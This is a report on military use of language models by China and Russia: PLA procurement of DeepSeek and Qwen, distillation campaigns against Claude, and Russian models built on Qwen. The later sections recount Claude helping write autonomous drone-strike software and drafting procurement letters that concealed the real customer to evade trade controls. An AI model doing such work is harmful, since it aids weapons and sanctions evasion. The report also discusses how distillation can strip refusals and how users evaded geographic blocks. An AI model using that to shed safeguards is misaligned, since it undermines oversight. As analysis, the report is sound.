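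The 9,000 requests cover much more than language models, including virtual reality equipment, data storage and robots. Probasco and colleagues did not count them by technique, because many were too vague or covered several techniques. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, which suggests experiments and prototypes. Outsiders can't easily check the findings, because the requests are no longer online and CSET does not cite individual documents.

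In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, described newer tenders that did name specific language models. The models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. In November 2026 a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China produced more examples. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the purchasing records the committees examined.

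| Date of request | Models | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model for a military office network, which staff could adapt | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui Province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
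| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building agents on a closed network | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and help with clinical decisions | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

A cyber range is a simulated network where people practise attack and defence. Both requests for a cyber range use the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so the second may be a repeat of the first. McFaul and Bresnick also describe undated requests for two DeepSeek systems, one to command groups of uncrewed vehicles and one to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

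The list includes office work, medicine, research and combat, as one would expect of a large organisation trying out a general-purpose technology. The May 2025 request is the most relevant to weapons engineering, because radar and infrared modelling can help designers make a vehicle harder to detect or help a sensor find one. The request also included restricted American chips to run the models on.

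McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". Their examples are requests, which show intent rather than deployment, and they caution that they can't make comprehensive claims about adoption. The House committees also did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

It is also unclear how common requests for DeepSeek are. In an October 2025 study, the Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for DeepSeek-based tools. They were posted on a PLA platform that publishes about 25,000 notices a day, most of them unrelated to AI. CSET's collection is a fairer comparison, with an average of about 2,250 AI-related requests per half-year. If that rate continued into 2025, requests for DeepSeek made up between 1% and 4% of AI-related requests, though the two studies used different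 methods. CSET has promised a full study of language-model procurement, which could give a better figure, but apparently had not published it by early December 2026.

### Private companies as suppliers

China's state arms conglomerates have struggled to develop this kind of technology, according to Probasco and colleagues, so the PLA has turned to commercial companies. Many of the requests they collected were meant to attract businesses that had never worked with the military. Units probably described sensitive needs so openly because these businesses had to understand a project before they could bid on it.

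The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, which supplies Huawei-based machines. Its defence customers include the PLA and China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state company that makes rockets and missiles, and their orders are worth tens of millions of renminbi. A contract award is stronger evidence than a tender because a supplier has agreed to deliver. But these contracts were all for hardware, so they show demand for machines that can run models but don't show which models the buyers run or what they use them for.

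The tenders are usually won by companies other than those that trained the models. An integrator can install DeepSeek's model for a military unit without dealing with DeepSeek, so a PLA tender that specifies Qwen does not prove that Alibaba, which develops Qwen, works for the PLA. Civilian companies also use Chinese models without dealing with the developers. IANS reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and told the House investigators that it had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer.

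Z.ai may have closer ties to the PLA. The House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which is thought to handle signals intelligence and cyber espionage, had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed, but the report's classified annex may contain more of the evidence.

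### What PLA researchers think of DeepSeek

The most direct statement of use comes from a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters. Jamestown reports that in May 2025 he said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. He did not say what the team used it for, so it could have been routine work such as reading and writing reports.

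PLA papers on DeepSeek are often enthusiastic and not always reliable. According to Jamestown's summaries, one paper says DeepSeek used 40% less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class, and another says it is an eighth of GPT-4's size and can therefore run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so both comparisons rest on guesses. DeepSeek's main models have 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, too much for a drone or even one of CTyun's eight-chip servers.

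Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too big for small autonomous vehicles and recommended the "more compact" V3, but the two are the same size because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model. Their stronger objections were that V3's reasoning was shallower and that it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also complained of unpredictable delays, results they could not reproduce on a disrupted network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Others feared that attackers could manipulate an open model or extract data from it.

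These disagreements suggest that in 2025 the PLA was still deciding where language models were useful. Enthusiasm in a journal is also weak evidence of adoption, because researchers in any army have reasons to promote the technology they study.

### From Llama to Chinese models

In 2023 and 2024, Chinese military researchers often started from Llama, although some were already using Chinese models such as ChatGLM. By 2025 the units in these studies were asking for DeepSeek and Qwen, and by 2026 for Kimi and MiniMax too. DataExa likewise moved from a mix of Chinese and foreign models to Qwen. The Chinese models had improved and handled Chinese well, and many PLA tenders also require domestic technology.

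This changes the argument about American releases. When the ChatBIT story broke, Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, treated it as a case for export controls. Meta replied in a statement that "a single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, and it was only partly right at the time, since researchers at the Academy of Military Science, AVIC and NORINCO had all chosen Llama.

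The argument is much stronger two years later. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so an American decision to stop publishing model weights would do little to hinder the PLA.

American releases still contributed to some of the models the PLA now requests. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 tender was most likely the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released that January, which it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's answers. If so, a unit that asked for a Chinese model would have received American weights that DeepSeek had trained further. Withholding future American models wouldn't undo that contribution. The name in a tender also doesn't reliably show which model the requested one was built from.

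The shift to domestic models may also be less complete than the papers and tenders suggest. After the publicity over ChatBIT, researchers had good reason not to mention an American base model, and military units would be unlikely to request one in a tender when procurement rules favour domestic products.

### Beijing's replies

China's Defence Ministry did not answer Reuters's questions about ChatBIT in 2024, and neither the PLA nor the Foreign Ministry replied to questions about the distillation papers in 2026. China has responded to the wider American accusations of copying by accusing Washington of AI "hegemonism" and arguing that American companies do similar things. Moonshot AI denied building Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations.

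Officials have been more willing to defend the companies. In October 2026, after Washington barred civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products, the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of defining national security too broadly. The Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm to China's interests, Zhang (2026) reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*. In Zhang's report, neither ministry addressed whether the PLA uses DeepSeek.

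The Chinese legal scholar Han Shuo has gone further than the government. According to Cheung, Han considers the American companies' contractual bans on distillation practically unenforceable and proposes a law that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners objected.

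## How are closed models copied through their outputs?

Chinese military teams tried distillation on GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the technique as now a widely used part of the final training of frontier models. Chinese commercial laboratories have applied it to closed American models on a far larger scale than anything in the military papers.

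### Matching probabilities or matching text

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss at each position in the text:

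loss = Σ p(w) × log [p(w) / q(w)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and it reaches zero when the two models agree about every token.

This requires the teacher's full list of probabilities, which closed services don't show. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, a paying customer can therefore only use a cruder form, in which the student learns to predict the words the teacher wrote:

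loss = −log q(w*)

Here w* is the token the teacher actually produced. Engineers use the same loss when they fine-tune a model on any other text.

Suppose the text so far is "The bridge is made of", and the teacher gives "steel" a probability of 60%, "stone" 30% and "wood" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The classic loss is 0.088, and from this one example the student learns that its probability for "steel" is too low and the other two are too high. If the customer sees only the word "steel", the loss is 0.92, and the student learns only to make "steel" more likely. It would need many of the teacher's completions of similar sentences to learn that "stone" is also a reasonable answer.

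Over many completions, the text loss in this example averages 0.986, which is the classic loss of 0.088 plus 0.898, a constant that depends only on the teacher. Minimising either loss therefore leads to the same result, but the text method needs more data. In a large experiment, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) similarly found that matching probabilities beat ordinary fine-tuning when data was scarce. The advantage shrank as they added data, although a stronger teacher restored it. A laboratory that has access only to text can partly compensate by collecting a lot more of it.

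The laboratory also needs a capable student, so it starts from a model that has already had its general training. Engineers choose prompts that exercise the skills they want to copy. They discard any of the teacher's replies that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run, and fine-tune the student on the rest. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the student is given problems with checkable answers and rewarded for solving them.

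Developers can also use the teacher model at other stages of training. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, describes developers using a stronger model to clean their training data and to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The training text may then contain nothing the teacher wrote, but the teacher's cleaning and grading still affect the student.

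### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A training question might be how long a 180-kilometre trip takes a lorry that drives at 45 kilometres an hour and rests for two hours. If the training data contains only the answer, "six hours", the student has almost nothing to learn from and could get it right by memorising it. A worked solution divides 180 by 45 to get four hours and then adds two. Each step follows easily from the one before, and the student can use the same steps with other numbers.

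For a hard programming problem, the reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, including mistakes and the checks that caught them. A student model that learns to write out such reasoning also does more computation before it answers. Cheung calls frontier reasoning "the prize" of Chinese distillation research because it is among the most expensive abilities to develop.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the data would be very hard to train on without the closed model's reasoning. American providers have reached the same conclusion, and many now hide the full reasoning or show customers only a summary. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, several Chinese laboratories still obtained some of Claude's reasoning.

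Anthropic also says that reasoning carries over between subjects. In its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the training exchanges contained little about either. If the same is true of weapons engineering, a laboratory that copied only a model's answers on programming and mathematics could unintentionally improve its own model's work on guidance or propulsion. Anthropic published no figures for this finding, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

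### What Anthropic counted

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report covers seven Chinese laboratories and gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
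| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that the campaigns described as running from May to July lasted all 92 days. By this measure, DeepSeek's rate was more than half of Alibaba's, which is not apparent from the totals. The other two laboratories were SenseTime, which bought recorded exchanges from data vendors, and MiniMax, which Anthropic says used a shell company to resell access to American models. Anthropic gives no total for either.

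In his Interconnects estimate for the February campaigns, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model, had 20 billion tokens, and CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion for DeepSeek-R1.

The assumption may be much too generous, because programming agents often resend the earlier conversation with each new request, and a raw count can include the same text many times. But even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have collected 151 billion tokens, over seven times the Olmo 3 set.

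Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says most of Z.ai's requests were for cleaning reasoning that Z.ai had already collected. DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. They also saved at least some of those exchanges for training.

Only Anthropic can see the logs behind these numbers. It attributes the campaigns to particular companies with "high confidence", but it also competes with those companies, and their cheaper models threaten its sales. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent check. DeepSeek's case shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. In February, Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. By July, on Anthropic's count, DeepSeek was making more than 150,000 exchanges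 every five hours.

### From a closed model to an army contractor

American officials and analysts worry that these campaigns also help the Chinese military. They describe a process in which a Chinese laboratory trains its model on the outputs of a closed American model and publishes the weights, and a contractor then installs the Chinese model for the military.

The evidence linking closed models to the laboratories said to have copied them comes mainly from the accusers. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it does not explain how it knows what went into those models. Anthropic is in a better position to observe the requests sent to Claude than to observe whether the replies were used for training.

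Anyone can check the second link, the public release of model weights, because the weights are on public sites. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), for example, dates the release of Kimi K3's weights to 26 July 2026 and analyses the model's published configuration. The link doesn't hold for every model, since Alibaba has kept some of its Qwen models closed.

The PLA's tenders and contracts support the claim that copied models reach the military. CNAS reports that PLA Unit 61716, which handles psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on DeepSeek. Anthropic has accused the developers of all four model families in the PLA's May 2026 tender (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax) of copying its models through their outputs.

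Nobody has publicly traced one version of a model from a distillation campaign to a military computer, so the connection between them is an inference. A name like Qwen covers several years of models, some of them older than the campaigns that Anthropic describes. The claim that the copied part of a model is the part that helps the military is also an inference. Given how many military units want these models, some probably run weights trained on Claude's outputs, but how much they gain from this is unknown.

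Other Chinese developers can also distil a published model without deceiving anyone. They can use the classic method, because anyone who has the weights can read all of the model's output probabilities.

Anthropic's report describes one case in which a request went to Claude itself rather than to a copied model. A user who was probably affiliated with the PLA asked Kimi to look for abnormal behaviour in surveillance data about one person, taken from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, forwarded the request to Claude. The user apparently did not know that an American company was receiving the data, which included footage from outside PLA facilities.

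### The Kimi K3 dispute

The American government took up the companies' complaint in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. In it, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported. He also conceded that the copies fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

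The argument grew much more heated after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within days the administration accused the company of copying Claude Fable, then Anthropic's best public model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models and objected only to large-scale covert copying. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that other researchers complained that officials had produced no evidence.

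The claim about Fable is weak. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3. Anthropic's report doesn't support the claim either. It describes campaigns against the older Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently an attempt by Z.ai to copy its cyber skills. Z.ai gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results.

More evidence supports the broader claim that Moonshot trained on Claude. Anthropic had counted 3.4 million exchanges by February, which left Moonshot time to use them in Kimi K3, announced in July. Many of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted between May and July probably came too late for Kimi K3 but could have helped its successors.

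Moonshot's denial cited "proprietary innovations", according to Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*. This is easy to believe of Kimi K3's architecture. The model divides its parameters among 896 "experts" and uses only 16 of them for any given token, and most of its layers use a fast form of attention that Moonshot had tried in an earlier model. Claude's answers would not have revealed how to build any of this. But a company can design its own architecture and still train it on someone else's outputs, so these innovations don't show whether Moonshot did so.

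On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and apply a double standard, because many American companies distil Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on them. This is a fair point about the newest American model, but a laboratory can learn from the previous one while the newest is still in development. Anthropic had also already published the numbers of exchanges and accounts involved, which are evidence, although Anthropic is an interested party.

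The charge of a double standard is partly right. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to use it. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026) recounts that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw a different irony, which was that Anthropic had trained its own models on vast amounts of internet text without asking permission.

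### Scoring models for signs of distillation

Before the dispute began, Chinese researchers had tried to measure how much models had learned from other companies' models (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*). They pressed each model to say who had made it and counted the false answers. They also had a language model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely each model's replies resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

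GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers about their identity, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. About a third of Qwen-Max's most clearly suspicious answers involved Claude. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 for resemblance to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, compared with 3.74 for Claude and 3.63 for Meta's Llama 3.1.

Cheung treats the study as proof that Chinese models have been distilled from Western ones, and says it corroborates the US Treasury Secretary's claim that the government found American watermarks in many of them. But Lee and colleagues didn't test for watermarks, and their own results show how far both scores can mislead:

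- The public web is full of ChatGPT's writing, so a model can learn to call itself GPT without anyone distilling it. The largest version of Llama 3.1 they tested falsely claimed another identity in 29% of tests before Meta's final tuning, a higher rate than DeepSeek-V3's 25%.
- A careful developer can remove the slips. Microsoft openly designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT, and it resembled GPT-4o as closely as GLM-4-Plus did, but it mostly named Microsoft as its maker. Final tuning cut the rate for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from 21% to zero.

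The study gives some reason to suspect that the Chinese models of 2024 had learned from the outputs of American models. It can't show whether their developers collected those outputs deliberately, how much they gained, or anything about Kimi K3.

### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

Cheung himself calls distillation's role important but "not decisive", and several people who train models agree. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point, with the big gains coming later from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Lambert also thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, and adds that the most powerful model is often not the best teacher. He expects copying to help most when a laboratory enters a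 field where it is far behind.

That last exception is relevant to military work, where a developer may have little data and no existing expertise to build on.

CNAS gives copying more weight. It argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into copying if it weren't worthwhile, and quotes a researcher at Fudan University who said Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that distillation saves scarce chips, because the American provider's hardware generates the data. These are good reasons to think that copying helps, but they don't establish how much, because a company would accept a cheap improvement of even a few per cent.

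Directly testing how much the copied data helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without that data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing test scores doesn't help much, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science. Those may be the easiest skills to copy, but they are also the ones a company short of chips would work on first.

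There is more agreement that copying mainly helps a laboratory catch up, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues. A joint British and American evaluation in July put Kimi K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, which fits that view. But military users don't necessarily need to overtake anyone. If copying lets a laboratory reach last year's American frontier six months sooner, the army also benefits six months sooner.

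The people and companies making these judgements also have their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI want protection from cheaper rivals, while Lambert and Zyphra's developer build models with the same kind of data and would be hurt by strict rules against using it.

### Do safeguards pass from teacher to student?

Anthropic says the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude "do not transfer" to a distilled model, but it gives no data. Cheung says more cautiously that such models "may not" keep them. Whether safeguards transfer depends partly on what counts as one. A closed provider's monitoring, filters and bans are not in the model's answers, so they can't pass to a model trained on those answers.

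A model learns to refuse during training and expresses its refusals in text, so a student model trained on its outputs could learn to refuse too. But those outputs would rarely include refusals, because a laboratory that wants programming skills sends programming questions and has good reason to discard any refusals it receives.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the request, and they did so almost every time. Student models trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities could pick up much more, as one would expect, because probabilities can reveal a tendency that seldom shows in the text. Customers of a closed service get only the text. The triggers were artificial, so ordinary refusals may transfer differently.

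Distillation can also damage the student's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that even students trained on a teacher's safe refusals became easier to manipulate. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) had more success teaching safety through written reasoning, but a gap between teacher and student remained.

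Other results, however, suggest that some safety training can carry over to a copy. Lee and colleagues noticed that Qwen-Max, when pressed, would decline to play a role and then identify itself as Claude, in wording much like Claude's own. They concluded that it had absorbed much of Claude's safety training, but they did not test whether it refused dangerous requests as reliably as Claude. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reported mixed results. Under one kind of attack, distilled models leaked private information 50% of the time, compared with 97% for ordinary instruction-tuned models, but they produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts.

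Anthropic's statement is therefore too strong as a claim about refusals, though it's a reasonable working assumption. A distilled model's safeguards depend mostly on what its own developer adds, and Chinese developers do add some. Moonshot, for example, reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits.

Missing safeguards matter less to an army than people have argued publicly. Engineers who hold the weights can remove many of the refusals themselves, whether the model inherited them from Claude or acquired them in its developer's own training in Beijing. Missing safeguards matter more to users without that skill, who have to use the published model unchanged.

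## What has Russia done with foreign models?

Russia has a much smaller AI industry than China, whose military can choose among strong domestic models. The state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex lead the Russian industry. Russia has been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine since 2022, and Western sanctions restrict its purchases of chips and cut Sber and other large banks off from most Western business. The government revised its official AI strategy in February 2024. According to Bondar (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia plans under this strategy to apply foreign algorithms and models at home, including in defence, rather than try to overtake the United States or China in frontier research.

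Russia has difficulty getting AI chips. Its imports of graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad* (2026). That figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the real fall was probably smaller. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian server with a "sovereign architecture" that still depends on the grey market for its AI chips.

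Sanctions have done far less to keep out models. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed only 54% of the tokens on its platform for business customers, while Qwen processed 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Chinese models are cheap, and Russians can pay for them more easily than for Western ones because many Western companies have left. Yandex offered GPT-OSS even though OpenAI doesn't serve Russia.

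The government has accepted this dependence. A revised version of its AI bill contained no power to ban foreign models. Experts quoted in Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) said that many Russian AI services are built on such models, and that a ban would have shut down working products. The law Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026 creates two official labels. The law firm Lidings explains in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that a "sovereign" model must be Russian throughout, while a "national" one may contain foreign components under an open licence. The March draft exempted all defence and security uses, so it would have left military developers free to build on any model.

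### Russian models with Chinese weights inside

When T-Technologies, the group behind T-Bank, released T-Lite and T-Pro in December 2024, it said it had started from Qwen 2.5 and asked why anyone would build expensive models when they could tune the best ones on the market (T-Technologies, 2024). T-Pro's download page, Hugging Face's *T-pro-it-1.0*, lists 142 billion tokens of further training, less than 1% of the about 18 trillion Alibaba used to train Qwen 2.5. The next version of T-Pro is based on a newer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *T-pro-it-2.0*.

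Some of the work on such models reduces the computation they need to handle Russian. By Meduza's rule of thumb, 100 tokens hold about 75 English words but only 35 to 40 Russian ones, so a model processes about twice as many tokens for the same number of words in Russian. Hugging Face's *Ruadapt* describes a project that changes how Qwen models split Russian text into tokens so that they need fewer of them. The classified-ads company Avito made a similar change to a small Qwen model, according to Featherless' *AvitoTech/avibe*.

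Sber has done more of the work itself. The Hugging Face model card *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* lists a Sber base model with 432 billion parameters, which the company has published along with copies saved during training. The design borrows a published memory-saving technique from DeepSeek, but that is different from starting with someone else's weights. In Sber's own comparison across 15 tests, the tuned model averaged 60.1, close to the 61.0 of DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from late 2025. It did much worse on a test of command-line work, scoring 13 to DeepSeek's 29.

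It is less clear whether Yandex has used foreign models. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper on T-Technologies' model, describes YandexGPT-5-Lite as fully trained by Yandex. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex* says the company started its newer Alice AI family from open-source weights, but doesn't say which ones. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on Sber's models, criticises Yandex and the telecoms group MTS for a lack of transparency about training.

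| Model | Developer | Starting weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Pro 1.0 | T-Technologies | Qwen 2.5 | Developer's statement |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Technologies | Qwen3-32B | Developer's model card |
| A-vibe | Avito | Qwen3-8B | Hosting company's page |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Sber | Sber's own | Developer's model card |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite | Yandex | Yandex's own | Paper on a rival model |
| Alice AI | Yandex | Unnamed open weights | Third-party catalogue |

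Russian officials and executives don't always mention the Chinese contribution. In July 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive, listed T-Pro 2.1 and Alice AI among the foundations of Russia's "sovereign" AI, according to the industry group AI Alliance (2026). Elsewhere, the AI Alliance quotes an expert who says the group's members have built their models independently of outside suppliers "from the very beginning". The model cards of T-Technologies, a member, contradict this. Under the new law, a model that contains Qwen's weights could be "national" at best.

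### Is there evidence of military use?

Bondar writes that Russia also adapts the civilian models Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for military use. Bondar's earlier CSIS paper, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, makes a similar claim in its summary. The body of that paper predicts only that the military "will likely" adapt commercial language models, and bases this largely on what Russian employers ask for in job advertisements.

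The same paper gives reasons to doubt that the Russian forces have made much progress with language models. Russian military specialists rate their text-analysis software at 1 to 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, which means it is still in early research. They rate image and sound analysis at 6 to 9. No certified military text system is in operational use. There is demand for one, since commanders spend more than 55% of their planning time on paperwork.

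However, certification doesn't reliably show which software soldiers use. Russian units streamed drone footage and coordinated attacks over Discord, a chat service for gamers, and many kept using it after Moscow banned it in 2024. Some of them probably use language models just as informally.

The most direct evidence reached Anthropic by accident, when DeepSeek secretly forwarded customer requests to Claude. Some came from an IT operator handling data from a Russian government agency associated with the Defence Ministry, and they included working login details for a government database. Anthropic mentions no weapon, so this shows that a foreign model was used on defence-related data, but not that it was used in combat or weapons design.

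The case also shows the risk of using a hosted model. The entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned a presidential council that officials who rely on Western language models for daily work will leak state secrets, the Jamestown Foundation reports. This operator had chosen a Chinese service, but the data still reached an American company. If the agency had run DeepSeek's published weights on its own machines, the login details would have stayed there.

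### The drone-swarm project

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes two Russian cases in its section on conventional weapons. In both, the users hid their location to get access to Claude itself, so neither is an example of using a copied model.

In the first case, a small team worked from mid-May 2026 on software for a swarm of attack drones that crash into their targets. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and test programs to coordinate the drones, guide them by camera in the final approach and locate enemy drone operators. A small onboard language model was meant to decide when to attack, observe or return. The design allowed the software to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval.

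The language model ran on the drone itself, which is unusual. It chose between broad behaviours, a task that suits a slow model, while separate vision software handled the steering. The team trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage to tell enemy equipment from Russian, and used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the demonstration target.

The team got as far as running simulations, loading code onto development boards and setting up the small computers that would run it. Anthropic doesn't report any flights or attacks. To be useful in a weapon, the code would still have to work despite vibration, jamming and bad weather.

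Anthropic judged the team to be freelancers who mixed civilian and military work, "not a Russian state entity". It linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance jobs. The team had ties to a regional university and claimed to have funding from the Defence Ministry, the National Technology Initiative and the Advanced Research Foundation, which funds military technology. Anthropic couldn't verify the funding, and freelancers have a reason to exaggerate their backing.

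News headlines left out these distinctions. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) could easily suggest a government programme, but the article gives only "Russia" as the location of some of the weapons work. "Russian" better fits another case, a hacking group whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, which Washington links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hacking group stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Trevithick's headline, *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (2026), labels all such users "adversaries".

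The team worked freelance, but the Russian state could still adopt its swarm program if it works. The Molniya, an attack drone made of foam and plywood, began with civilian engineers and volunteers in garages. Once it proved useful at the front, the state paid to mass-produce it. Bondar regards this as a pattern in Russian procurement.

### The Moscow procurement manager

In the second case, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to help source dual-use goods, probably for government and defence customers. The goods included German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar-cell wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The user had also won a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit.

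Claude searched for suppliers and intermediaries in third countries, drafted tenders and requests for quotes, and gathered prices for about 40 items per tender. The letters concealed the real customer. In briefings to the bureau's director, the manager described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

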